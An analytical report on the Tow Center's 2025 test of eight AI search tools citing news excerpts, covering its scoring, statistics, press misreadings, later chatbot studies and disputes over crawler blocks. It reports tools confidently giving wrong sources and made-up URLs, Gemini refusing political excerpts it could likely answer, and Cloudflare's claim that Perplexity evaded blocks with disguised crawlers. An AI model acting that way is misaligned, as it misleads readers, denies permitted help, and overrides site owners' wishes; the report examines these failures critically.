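# The Tow Center's March 2025 test of how eight AI search tools cite news

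## How the test was built and scored

In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of how accurately eight AI search tools identify the sources of news articles. These tools, which include ChatGPT Search and Perplexity, are chatbots that can search the live web and answer in prose with links. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked where each excerpt came from. They reported in the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* that more than 60 percent of the 1,600 answers were wrong.

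### How an AI search tool arrives at an answer

Each of these tools connects a language model, a program that generates text, to some form of web search. Google and OpenAI have described the process for their current products. The February 2025 versions may have differed in detail, but the outline is the same.

1. The model determines whether a search would improve the answer. Often it does not search at all. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, examined about 14,000 logged conversations from LMArena, a site where people compare models. They found that 34 percent of responses from Google's Gemini and 24 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4o came without any explicit fetching of online content.
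2. If the model does search, it writes its own query. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the product typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider. In OpenAI's example, a researcher's full-sentence question about drugs that target a protein called CCR8 turns into a string of five keywords.
3. The model processes the pages or page summaries that come back, and may search again with a narrower query. Searching for pages and reading them before writing is known as retrieval.
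4. The model composes the answer and adds links. In the version that Google offers to software developers, each link comes with markers for where the passage it supports begins and ends.

A mistake at any step can spoil the answer, and retrieval seems to be the weakest step. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University tested six chatbots on daily news questions in February 2026. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of their work, reports that retrieval failures were the most common cause of wrong answers, at 38.8 percent.

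Matching an exact phrase in a search engine is much simpler. A search for a sentence in quotation marks returns only pages that contain those words in that order, as Google's *How we're improving search results when you use quotes* explains. Without the quotation marks, Google also looks for related terms. Either way, the address of each result comes from the engine's own record of a page it has visited. An AI search tool can lose the exact wording at the second step. If the model turns a paragraph about one city's budget vote into a query about city budgets, it drops the exact wording that identifies the article, and the search may return a dozen similar stories. When a search engine finds no match, it shows a message that there are no results, whereas a language model can still compose a fluent answer from whatever it has.

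### The November 2024 forerunner

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar had already run a smaller version of the test, on ChatGPT Search alone, soon after OpenAI launched it, and reported it in Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024). They took 200 quotes from 20 publishers, ten articles each, and asked ChatGPT to identify the source of each quote. It gave partly or wholly wrong answers 153 times. Only seven answers included wording that signaled doubt, such as "it's possible" or a statement that ChatGPT could not find the article.

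Forty of the 200 quotes came from publishers that had blocked OpenAI's search crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and collects their content, so the researchers expected some failures. Even if ChatGPT got all forty wrong, at least 113 of its wrong answers were about publishers that had not blocked the crawler.

The researchers also repeated some queries and usually got a different answer each time. Asked twice about a quote from the Washington Post, ChatGPT first credited the New York Times, with the wrong date and no link. The second time, it named the right article, publisher and date and gave a working link. They thought the likely cause was the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is.

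### Sample, prompt and labels in 2025

The researchers chose 20 news publishers with differing stances on AI, including some that allowed the tools' crawlers, some that blocked them, and some that had agreements with AI companies or were suing them. They picked ten articles at random from each publisher and selected an excerpt from each article by hand. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

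The eight tools were OpenAI's ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and its paid version Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and two versions of xAI's Grok (Grok 2 and a beta of Grok 3). In February 2025, the researchers ran 1,600 queries, testing each tool on ten articles from each of twenty publishers. Every publisher and every tool counts equally in the pooled error rate, so the Texas Tribune has the same weight as USA Today, and a tool's weight doesn't depend on how many people use it. Perplexity and Grok each count twice because two versions of each were tested. A typical user's experience could therefore be better or worse than the pooled rate suggests.

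The prompt asked for "the headline, original publisher, publication date, and URL" of the article, as quoted in the newsletter post *AI search engines are mostly wrong*. The researchers graded whether the tool had found the correct article, publisher and URL, but did not grade the date. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) mistakenly says that an answer needed all four elements to count as completely correct.

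The researchers graded by hand, using six labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | Article, publisher and URL all correct |
| Correct but Incomplete | Some of the three correct, the rest missing |
| Partially Incorrect | Some of the three correct, others wrong |
| Completely Incorrect | All three wrong or missing |
| Not Provided | No information given |
| Crawler Blocked | The publisher's robots.txt file disallows the tool's crawler |

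Unlike the other five labels, the last one describes the publisher rather than the answer. It is based on the publisher's robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers it does not want. A tool can still answer a query about a blocked publisher, rightly or wrongly, and the researchers report both outcomes. An answer can therefore have more than one label, so adding up the labels can count the same answer twice.

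In an invented example, the excerpt comes from a story headlined "Council Votes to Close Harbor Bridge" in a newspaper called the Eastport Courier. A tool gives the correct headline, newspaper and date, but its link leads to an error page. The answer is Partially Incorrect because the article and publisher are right and the URL is wrong. If the tool had left out the link, the answer would have been Correct but Incomplete. If the link had worked, the answer would have been Correct, even if the date were wrong.

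Plagiarism Today takes the figure of more than 60 percent to cover both incorrect labels. If so, the Harbor Bridge answer counts as an error, just like an answer that credits the story to another newspaper. A dead link is a loss for a publisher hoping for visitors, but a reader who only wants to know where the passage came from still learns the source and can find the story by searching for its headline. The combined rate is a sound measure of how often a tool gave a citation with something wrong in it, but it overstates how often a tool misidentified the source.

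The November 2024 test also graded three items, but they were publisher, date and URL. The February 2025 test did not grade the date, so a wrong date could lose a point only in the earlier test. Because the grading and the excerpts both changed, ChatGPT's 153 wrong answers in the first test and 134 in the second are a poor measure of whether it had improved.

### The objection that the task is atypical

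An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the 2024 study by calling it "an atypical test of our product" and saying that misattribution was hard to address without data and methodology that the Tow Center had withheld.

According to the Columbia Journalism Review article, the researchers had described their method and observations to OpenAI but had not shared the data before publication. OpenAI's second complaint was therefore correct about the data until the study was published. The article linked to a public repository, Tow Center's *Evaluating OpenAI Search Functionality*. Its main file lists, for each quote, the source article's URL, the prompt, ChatGPT's answer, a link to the conversation, the points for publisher, date and URL, whether the article was paywalled, and where it ranked on Google and Bing. A second file records which publishers allowed OpenAI's crawlers as of November 13, 2024.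 OpenAI or anyone else could use these files to check the grading line by line. The 2025 article also ends with a link for downloading its data.

The complaint that the task is unrealistic has some merit. Few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot and ask who published it, and Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar concede in the 2025 Columbia Journalism Review article that their design "may not reflect typical user behavior". They chose the task in 2024 because it let them assess systematically whether the tool they were testing could find and cite publishers' content. An excerpt has one original source, known in advance, which leaves little room for dispute in grading, while an ordinary question about the news may have many acceptable answers and sources. In 2025 they also cited the ease with which a traditional search engine handles the task. They did not expect the tools to get everything right,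 but expected them to decline or express uncertainty when they could not determine the answer.

The makers of AI search tools may not have designed them to trace quotations, but a tool unsuited to that task can still reply that it found no match. Plagiarism Today makes this point in answer to the charge that the test was unfair, arguing that presenting wrong articles was a bigger problem than failing to find the right ones. The objection does mean, however, that the error rate of above 60 percent on excerpts can't be used to predict how often answers to ordinary news questions carry a bad citation.

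Some evidence suggests that sources matter to people who use these tools. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports on a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford. Among chatbot users who clicked through to original sources, 44 percent did so to verify facts and 43 percent to check the source. But only 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot. Looking for the source of an answer is also a different task from finding the article a passage came from.

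OpenAI's comment on the 2025 study, as the researchers quote it, repeats most of the earlier statement but omits the sentence about an atypical test.

### What the choice of excerpts does to a comparison with Google

The study cannot fairly compare Google with the AI search tools, because the researchers used Google to choose the questions and kept only excerpts whose source it found. For example, if Google could find the source of 80 out of every 100 passages picked at random from news articles, a test using only those 80 would give it a score of 100 percent. It would get the same score whatever its true rate. The researchers do not report how many candidate excerpts they discarded, so readers cannot calculate Google's true rate from the study.

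The standard of success also differs. Google passes if the article appears anywhere in the first three results, from which a person then picks it out, while an AI search tool has to identify a single article and give its publisher and URL.

Using passages that Google finds easily probably helped the tools' scores, since other search systems are likely to find them more easily too. Excerpts chosen without checking Google first might well have produced more errors. The selection also serves a legitimate purpose, because it shows that every source was on the web and within reach of an ordinary search, so the errors can't be explained by the articles being impossible to find. It doesn't show that every tool had access to them, since a publisher can allow Google's search crawler and block others.

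### Sampling error and single runs

The researchers gave each excerpt to each tool once. They warn that running the same prompts again would very probably produce different outputs, as the Washington Post example from 2024 suggests. This matters much more for individual answers than for totals.

A single run of 200 excerpts is enough to estimate a tool's average error rate, but not to tell whether the tool fails on the same excerpts every time. A tool that always gets the same half wrong would produce about 100 wrong answers, and so would one with an even chance of being wrong on any excerpt, on any run. A single run also can't show whether a particular wrong answer is what the tool would usually give.

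How precise the average is depends mainly on the number of queries. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, or 67 percent. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which for an observed share *p* in *n* queries runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. (If one repeated the whole test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate.) For 134 out of 200 the result is roughly 60 to 73 percent. The study can therefore support the claim that ChatGPT got most of these excerpts wrong.

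Results for a single publisher are less certain, because each rests on only ten excerpts. ChatGPT correctly identified one of the ten from the San Francisco Chronicle, and the same formula gives a range of roughly 2 to 40 percent for its underlying success rate. A tool that normally identified a third of the Chronicle's articles could score one in ten by chance, and so could a tool that almost never succeeded. Any ranking of publishers by these scores is therefore unreliable, except perhaps at the extremes.

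The queries are probably not independent, although both intervals treat them as if they were. Articles from the same publisher share a website, a paywall and a crawler policy, so a tool that fails on one is more likely to fail on another. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of queries per group and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a group. With ten excerpts per publisher and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 200 queries carry about as much information as 71 independent ones, and ChatGPT's range widens to roughly 55 to 77 percent wrong answers, which is still a majority.

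The largest differences between tools are too big for these uncertainties to explain. Perplexity's error rate was 37 percent and Grok 3's was 94 percent, with simple confidence intervals of about 31 to 44 and 90 to 97, and both tools were tested on the same excerpts. Gaps of five or ten points deserve more caution. The intervals don't apply to news publishers in general, because the researchers chose the 20 publishers for contrast rather than at random. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar state that they do not intend their findings to apply to all models or all news organizations.

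## Wrong answers, confidence and the paid versions

### Error rates by tool

The eight tools had an overall error rate of more than 60 percent, with individual rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article. ChatGPT gave 134 wrong answers, an error rate of 67 percent. TechSpot reports that Copilot gave 16 completely correct answers, 14 "partially correct" and 66 completely incorrect, and declined to answer 104 times. If the 14 are those the researchers labeled Partially Incorrect, Copilot's error rate was 40 percent.

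Together these four tools gave about 476 wrong answers to 800 queries, just under 60 percent, so the other four (Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok 2) must have averaged slightly more than 60 percent. The seven tools other than Grok 3 were wrong on more than 55 percent of their queries, so Grok 3 alone doesn't account for the high total.

ChatGPT's results confirm that "incorrect" includes partly incorrect answers. TechSpot reports that 28 percent of ChatGPT's answers were completely right and 57 percent were completely wrong. Since 57 percent of 200 is 114, about 20 of the 134 answers counted as incorrect must have been only partly wrong. About ten answers fit none of these groups and were presumably correct but incomplete, such as one that named the right article and publisher but gave no URL.

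An answer counted as partly incorrect even if only its URL was wrong. This rule affected Grok 3 most, because 154 of its citations led to error pages. The researchers note that Grok often linked to a made-up address even when it had identified the right article, so its 94 percent error rate is higher than the share of answers in which it named the wrong one.

### Doubt and declining

The researchers also looked at how often the tools expressed doubt, because a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. ChatGPT expressed doubt in 15 of its 200 answers, up from seven in the November 2024 test, and never declined to answer. At least 119 of its 134 wrong answers carried no warning.

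Counting expressions of doubt shows how often a tool hedges, but not whether it hedges where doubt is warranted. A tool that added "it's possible" to every answer would appear cautious without helping readers tell which answers to doubt. A later Columbia Journalism Review article on how people use chatbots refers to Tow Center research in which AI systems sounded certain when wrong or tentative when right. It also describes how participants in a study called GAIN scanned citations for outlets such as the New York Times or CNN as a shortcut to judging credibility. Such readers may give more weight to a familiar name beside a wrong answer than to a "might" in the text.

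Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. On the reading above, 80 of its 96 answers (83 percent) contained an error. TechSpot puts Copilot's inaccuracy at roughly 70 percent, apparently by counting only the 66 completely incorrect answers. Copilot's error rate across all queries was 40 percent, close to Perplexity's 37, but it was that low because Copilot declined so many queries. It was completely right on only 8 percent of the excerpts.

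A tool can decline to answer for reasons other than the limits of what it found. Gemini refused excerpts that appeared to concern politics, even when the publisher allowed its crawler. In its standard reply, it said it couldn't help with "elections and political figures right now" and suggested Google Search. These refusals depended on the excerpt's subject, so Gemini might have refused even if it could have found the article.

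Every tool except Copilot was more likely to give a wrong answer than to acknowledge its limits. The researchers had expected some failures, so this is a more serious criticism than the error rate alone.

### Free and paid versions

Perplexity Pro cost $20 a month and Grok 3 cost $40. Both gave more right answers than their free counterparts but also had higher error rates, which is possible because some queries end with no answer. The researchers attribute the higher error rates mainly to the paid tools' tendency to give a definite wrong answer instead of declining.

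An invented example shows how this works. Two tools receive the same 200 queries:

| | Free tool | Paid tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 100 |
| Wrong | 40 | 100 |
| Declined | 80 | 0 |
| Right answers as a share of all queries | 40% | 50% |
| Error rate (wrong answers as a share of all queries) | 20% | 50% |
| Accuracy among answers given | 67% | 50% |

Suppose that the free tool answers 120 queries, 80 correctly and 40 incorrectly. The paid tool matches it on those and also answers another 80, getting 20 right and 60 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the free tool scores 80 − 40*c* and the paid tool 100 − 100*c*, so the paid tool scores higher only when *c* is below one third. A person who checks every answer before using it loses little from a wrong one and may prefer the paid tool. Someone who copies citations straight into a report would do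 better with the free one.

A tool with a higher error rate doesn't always give less reliable answers. If the free tool had instead given 40 right answers and 40 wrong ones and declined 120 times, half of its answers would have been right, as with the paid tool. Its error rate would still have been 20 percent, compared with 50 percent for the paid tool. The Decoder's *Study finds AI search engines struggle with news attribution* says that the paid services performed worse than the free ones, which is true of their error rate but not of their number of right answers.

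Grok 3 was wrong on about 188 of 200 queries, so it gave at most about 12 right answers, and Grok 2 gave fewer. A subscriber therefore got at most about 12 more correct citations per 200 queries than a Grok 2 user.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of price. Grok 2 and Grok 3 are different models, and Grok 3 was still in beta, so its readiness to answer may have come from its training, its search system or its unfinished state. With only two pairs of products, the study can't support a general rule about paid AI. It does show that paying for either paid version in February 2025 didn't reduce the risk of a wrong citation.

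### Misreadings in press coverage

Several reports described the error rate of more than 60 percent too broadly. Futurism said the study showed that an astounding proportion of AI search results are incorrect, and Voronoi's *Ranked* presented the error rates as "AI hallucination rates". The test measured how often the tools made errors in citing news excerpts, not how often they state false facts about the news or err on other subjects.

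Other reports treated one type of error as if it accounted for all of them. Gizmodo's headline, *AI Search Engines Invent Sources for ~60% of Queries, Study Finds*, implies that every wrong answer named a made-up source, but many credited the excerpt to a real article that it didn't come from. Gizmodo also gives Grok's error rate as 97 percent instead of 94. *AI Search Engines Fabricate News Citations, Undermining Publishers* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, says that over 60 percent of responses had wrong or broken links, but links were only one of the three things the researchers graded.

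Fortune (2025) wrote that AI search engines are "confidently wrong over 60% of the time", which merges the error rate with a separate finding about confidence. The error rate, pooled across the eight tools, counts every wrong answer, whether or not the tool expressed doubt. The distinction makes little difference for ChatGPT, since at most 15 of its wrong answers carried a warning.

Some articles about the test described it incorrectly. Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* says that Gemini was completely correct once "in 10 attempts". Gemini received 200 excerpts, and ten was the number of publishers that allowed its crawler. *AI search has a news citation problem* (Price, 2025) lists Google's AI Overviews, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI among the tools tested. The researchers tested none of these, and the list omits DeepSeek, which they did test.

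### Chatbots and same-day news in 2026

Chatbots did much better on a different task in more recent research. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Stanford test of six chatbots. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the researchers collected new articles from six BBC News services, each in a different language. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write multiple-choice questions about details in the articles, such as a figure or a place. Each chatbot answered the same 2,100 questions with web search turned on.

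| Chatbot | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (an older, smaller model) | 69.0% |

In April 2026, the researchers asked one day's questions both with and without the five answer options. Average accuracy was 86.9 percent with the options and about 70 or 71 percent without them. Accuracy fell 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. People rarely give a chatbot five answers to choose from, so the lower figures are closer to ordinary use.

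Retrieval problems accounted for 71.5 percent of the errors. In a little over half of these cases the chatbot found nothing adequate, and in the rest it found a source on the same topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots answered 10 to 12 percent, based on English-language sources. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other five services. The researchers used three language models to classify the errors, and all three agreed in only 54.5 percent of cases, so the exact split between categories is uncertain. In a separate experiment, accuracy on the US and Canada questions fell by 31 to 46 points without web search, which supports the general point that retrieval matters.

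Links were a poor guide to accuracy here too. GPT-5 cited at least one URL in 97.8 percent of its responses but ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in only 84.7 percent and ranked third.

### Questions with a false premise

Suzgun and colleagues also tested how four of the chatbots handle questions that contain a mistake. They gave each chatbot 100 questions in which they had altered one detail of a real story. For example, the BBC had described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but the altered question asked who made up the group of six survivors. One answer option repeated the description of the dead, and the sixth was that there was not enough information to answer.

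These four chatbots scored between 88 and 96 percent on unaltered questions. Grok 4 scored 70 percent on the altered ones, while GPT-5 scored only 19 percent, close to random guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78 percent of the false premises but chose the right answer in only 46 percent of cases. The test is the nearest recent parallel to the Tow Center's finding on declining to answer, because the chatbots again had to recognize when they had no good answer. The questions were all in English and covered only four days, and the researchers treat the results as suggestive.

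A test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, was more encouraging. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines. The test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. Widely circulated propaganda probably attracts published corrections, which a search can find. Nobody had published corrections of the details the Stanford researchers changed, because those errors existed only in their questions.

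### When a tool does not search

Some wrong answers may occur because the tool did not search the web. The Tow Center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) discusses a test by Wired, run hours after the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT answered that the raid had not happened. Wired called such answers "expected behavior" because the training data for the version it used ended in September 2024.

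The Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question again on January 5, two days after the attack, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that old training data was not the real problem. The center thinks ChatGPT is inconsistent about when to search. Searching takes time and computing power, so AI companies use automated systems to decide which questions need it, and these systems can misjudge a question. A Perplexity spokesperson gave Wired a similar explanation for one of Perplexity's wrong answers, saying the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted fewer resources to it.

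One pair of answers is weak evidence, and more news coverage was available on January 5 than in the first hours. Still, a model with old training data can answer correctly if it searches, so the age of the data can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues found that Gemini and GPT-4o often answered without fetching anything, which also makes the Tow Center's account plausible, although many of those conversations may not have needed a search. The Tow Center calls it a product defect when a tool doesn't search to answer a plain question about current events, since the companies advertise live search as the way their tools stay current.

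The 2025 test can't show how often this happened. The researchers graded the answers, and a wrong citation can look the same whether the tool searched badly or didn't search at all.

### Why the 2026 results do not measure improvement

Grok 3's 94 percent wrong in the Tow Center's 2025 test and Grok 4's 95 percent right in the 2026 Stanford test are not directly comparable. The Stanford test asked for facts, which a chatbot could take from any source. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and still answered 90.4 percent of the questions correctly, but in the Tow Center's test, crediting another outlet's article would have been an error. The Stanford questions also offered five options, so a guess would be right one time in five, while a guessed URL almost never works. Finally, the Stanford questions all came from a single, well-indexed news organization, whereas the Tow Center used 20 publishers.

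*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) examined how AI models use Canadian journalism. The models named a Canadian source in the text of only 28 percent of responses, but they named the outlet 74 to 97 percent of the time when the prompt asked for it. The Tow Center's prompt always asked for the publisher, so its results provide little evidence of how often a tool names one unprompted. A European Broadcasting Union study graded the sourcing of answers to news questions. ASIS International reports that the study found a significant sourcing problem in 72 percent of Gemini's responses, compared with less than 25 percent for the other assistants.

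To measure progress since February 2025, someone would have to give newer tools the same task and grade them by the same rules. Nobody appears to have published such a rerun. The list of Tow Center articles in the Columbia Journalism Review includes none through early December 2025, and the January 2026 article is about a single news event. A rerun would also need fresh excerpts, because the original test data is now public and a tool that searches the web might find the answers there.

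## Answers drawn from publishers that had blocked crawlers

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar also compared each tool's answers with the publishers' robots.txt files. They expected a tool to answer correctly about publishers that allowed its crawler and to decline to answer about those that blocked it. The results often differed from both expectations, and the Columbia Journalism Review article lists as a main finding that several chatbots "seemed to bypass" publishers' preferences. Whether the chatbots actually bypassed them depends partly on what a robots.txt block covers.

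### What a robots.txt block covers

A publisher that wants Perplexity's crawler to stay away from its whole site puts two lines in its robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: PerplexityBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the second gives the part of the site it is forbidden to visit, where a single slash means every page. The file is only a request, so the website still sends pages to a crawler that ignores it, unless the publisher also uses a firewall or similar tool to recognize and block it.

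AI companies' programs visit web pages to collect training data, to build a search index, or to fetch a page because a user has just asked a question. OpenAI has a separately named program for each purpose, so a publisher can refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's search answers. Perplexity has no training crawler, because Perplexity says that it does not build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists two Perplexity programs, one for search and one that acts for users. The current rules are roughly as follows:

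| Company | Training | Search index | Fetching a page for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot follows robots.txt | OAI-SearchBot follows robots.txt | ChatGPT-User: robots.txt "may not apply" |
| Perplexity | None | PerplexityBot follows robots.txt | Perplexity-User reportedly ignores robots.txt in most cases |
| Google | Google-Extended, a setting in robots.txt | Googlebot follows robots.txt | Several fetchers, outside Google's promise about automatic crawls |

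The entry for Perplexity-User comes from Temso's *Perplexity-User*, a bot directory page that attributes the policy to Perplexity's documentation. OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT-User is newer than the Tow Center's test. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that until December 9, 2025, OpenAI's documentation indicated that all three of its programs would comply with robots.txt, so in February 2025 a publisher could expect a block to cover users' requests too.

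The researchers describe Google-Extended as a crawler, but it is a control setting, which Google's *Changelog* calls a "product token". According to Google, it has no user agent of its own (the name a program gives when it requests a page), and Google's existing crawlers visit the pages. A publisher that disallows Google-Extended still receives visits from Googlebot, but tells Google not to use its pages to train Gemini or as sources for Gemini's answers. The mistake doesn't affect the researchers' count of publishers that had opted out of Gemini. However, a publisher couldn't detect a violation from its visitor logs, since Google would already hold the page.

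### Access and accuracy in the test

Five of the eight tools had publicly named crawlers: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, Copilot and Gemini. DeepSeek and the two versions of Grok did not, so publishers couldn't single them out in robots.txt, and the researchers couldn't compare their answers with the access publishers allowed them. This part of the study therefore covers 1,000 of the 1,600 queries.

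Nine of the 20 publishers blocked Perplexity's crawler, yet Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from their articles. The free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, even though National Geographic had blocked the crawler and had no formal relationship with Perplexity.

The researchers write that ChatGPT answered fewer questions about publishers that blocked it than the other chatbots did. ChatGPT never declined a query, so they presumably mean that it gave fewer correct answers.

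Access didn't ensure a correct answer either. Copilot declined more queries than any other tool, although no publisher in the sample blocked its crawler. Microsoft's Bing search engine uses the same crawler, so a publisher that blocked it would also disappear from Bing. Ten publishers, which supplied 100 of the excerpts, permitted Gemini's crawler. Gemini gave only one completely correct answer in the whole test, so its success rate on those 100 excerpts was at most 1 percent.

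Copilot may have had less access than the publishers' robots.txt files suggest. Publishers can also restrict it with tags in the web page. Search Engine Journal reports that under Bing's rewritten guidelines, the NOARCHIVE tag keeps a page out of Copilot's answers, while NOCACHE limits Copilot to the page's URL, title and snippet. If any of the 20 publishers used these tags and Microsoft already applied them this way in February 2025, some pages that robots.txt allowed were not fully open to Copilot. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't see whether publishers used other blocking tools, such as Cloudflare's.

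When the researchers asked Microsoft for comment, it said that it respects robots.txt and honors the directions of websites that don't want their content "used with the company's generative AI models". It did not address the findings.

### Whether a right answer means an ignored block

A tool can identify an article in several ways without its crawler visiting the publisher's site. The researchers recognize this and conclude only that Perplexity "may have disregarded" National Geographic's preferences.

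- **Copies elsewhere.** Another website may have republished the article, with or without permission, as when ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today story.
- **Quotations on open pages.** A blog, forum or rival news report may have quoted the passage and named its source.
- **Another company's search index.** A search provider whose crawler the publisher allows may have supplied the headline and URL.
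- **Training data.** The language model may have learned the article before the publisher blocked crawlers, or from a copy.

Any of these could account for some of Perplexity Pro's successes, which made up less than a third of the blocked excerpts. The free version's identification of all ten National Geographic excerpts is harder to explain. If it had an independent one-in-three chance on each excerpt, about the rate that Pro achieved, the probability of identifying all ten would be (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. The chance of this happening for at least one of the nine blocked publishers would still be only about 1 in 6,600. The ten successes therefore probably had a common cause that applied to National Geographic's articles in general.

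Quotations are unlikely to explain all ten answers, because the researchers picked the articles at random and someone would have had to quote the chosen passage from each one. Training data is also an unlikely explanation, since a model's training would have to capture ten particular articles well enough for it to name them, and couldn't include any published after it ended. Copies could explain all ten only if another site routinely republished National Geographic's articles, and then at least some of the links would probably lead to the copies.

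An outside search index is a much better explanation. Google could find the source of every excerpt, so at least one search engine had indexed all ten articles. Perplexity also says on its help page that it works with third-party crawlers to build its index. It says it has updated its agreements with them so that they too respect robots.txt, "particularly for news publisher sites", but doesn't say when. A block on PerplexityBot doesn't apply to a crawler with a different name, so a third party could have crawled National Geographic and passed the results to Perplexity without violating the site's robots.txt.

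Perplexity says it respects robots.txt and won't index the full or partial text of a blocked page, but may still index the domain, the headline and "a brief factual summary". The tool could therefore also name an article without having read it, if an excerpt about an unusual animal or an excavation matched only one headline. This could easily produce a success rate of a third, and perhaps ten out of ten for a magazine with distinctive subjects.

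Ignoring the block would also explain all ten, and in 2024 the developer Robb Knight and Wired had both reported evidence that Perplexity ignored robots.txt. Perplexity attributes such reports to a feature, since disabled, that let users request a summary of a specific URL even if the publisher had blocked the crawler. That feature doesn't explain the National Geographic result, because the researchers supplied an excerpt and no URL.

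The researchers also cite a Press Gazette report that the New York Times, which blocked Perplexity's crawler, received 146,000 visits from Perplexity in January 2025, more than any other news site. The visits show that Perplexity linked to the Times, which Perplexity's policy on headlines would allow, but they don't show that it had read the articles.

The National Geographic result is good evidence that the block failed to keep the magazine out of Perplexity's answers, and much weaker evidence that Perplexity's own crawler ignored the block. The magazine's server logs might have shown whether it did, but neither National Geographic nor Perplexity responded to the researchers.

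### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and sells tools for blocking bots, ran a test in 2025 that ruled out most of the innocent explanations. Corral, Singhal and colleagues report in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that they bought new domains that no search engine had indexed. They barred all crawlers with a robots.txt file and added firewall rules against Perplexity's two declared programs. When they asked Perplexity about the domains, it still described their contents in detail. Because the sites were new and unindexed, that information could not have come from copies, quotations or old training data.

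Cloudflare found that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared programs, requests arrived from a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. This program used changing network addresses, none of them on Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared Perplexity-User. In the same test, ChatGPT's program stopped after reading the robots.txt file, or when a site returned a block page instead.

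Perplexity rejected the accusation. In CyberScoop's *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers*, a spokesperson called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch", said its screenshots showed "that no content was accessed" and denied that the bot was Perplexity's. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes a fuller reply, in which Perplexity said Cloudflare had mistaken unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question differs from crawling, in which a program visits millions of pages whether or not anyone has asked about them.

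If Perplexity's figure is right, Perplexity accounted for at most 1.5 percent of the traffic that Cloudflare attributed to it. Cloudflare's estimate of the scale would then be far too high, but that wouldn't explain how Perplexity could describe pages on unpublished domains. The distinction between fetching and crawling could justify ignoring robots.txt when a user asks about a site, but it is a weaker defense of getting past a firewall by posing as a person's browser, if Perplexity did that. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the dispute, because a month earlier it had launched a service that let customers block AI crawlers or charge them. Its finding about the test domains is still more direct evidence than the Tow Center's, because Cloudflare controlled the sites and could see the requests.

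Cloudflare published its post about six months after the Tow Center's test, so the post can't show how Perplexity identified the National Geographic articles, but it does make it more plausible that Perplexity ignored the block. Cloudflare also observed that when it successfully blocked the undeclared crawler, Perplexity drew on other websites and gave vaguer answers, so Perplexity was using the other routes as well.

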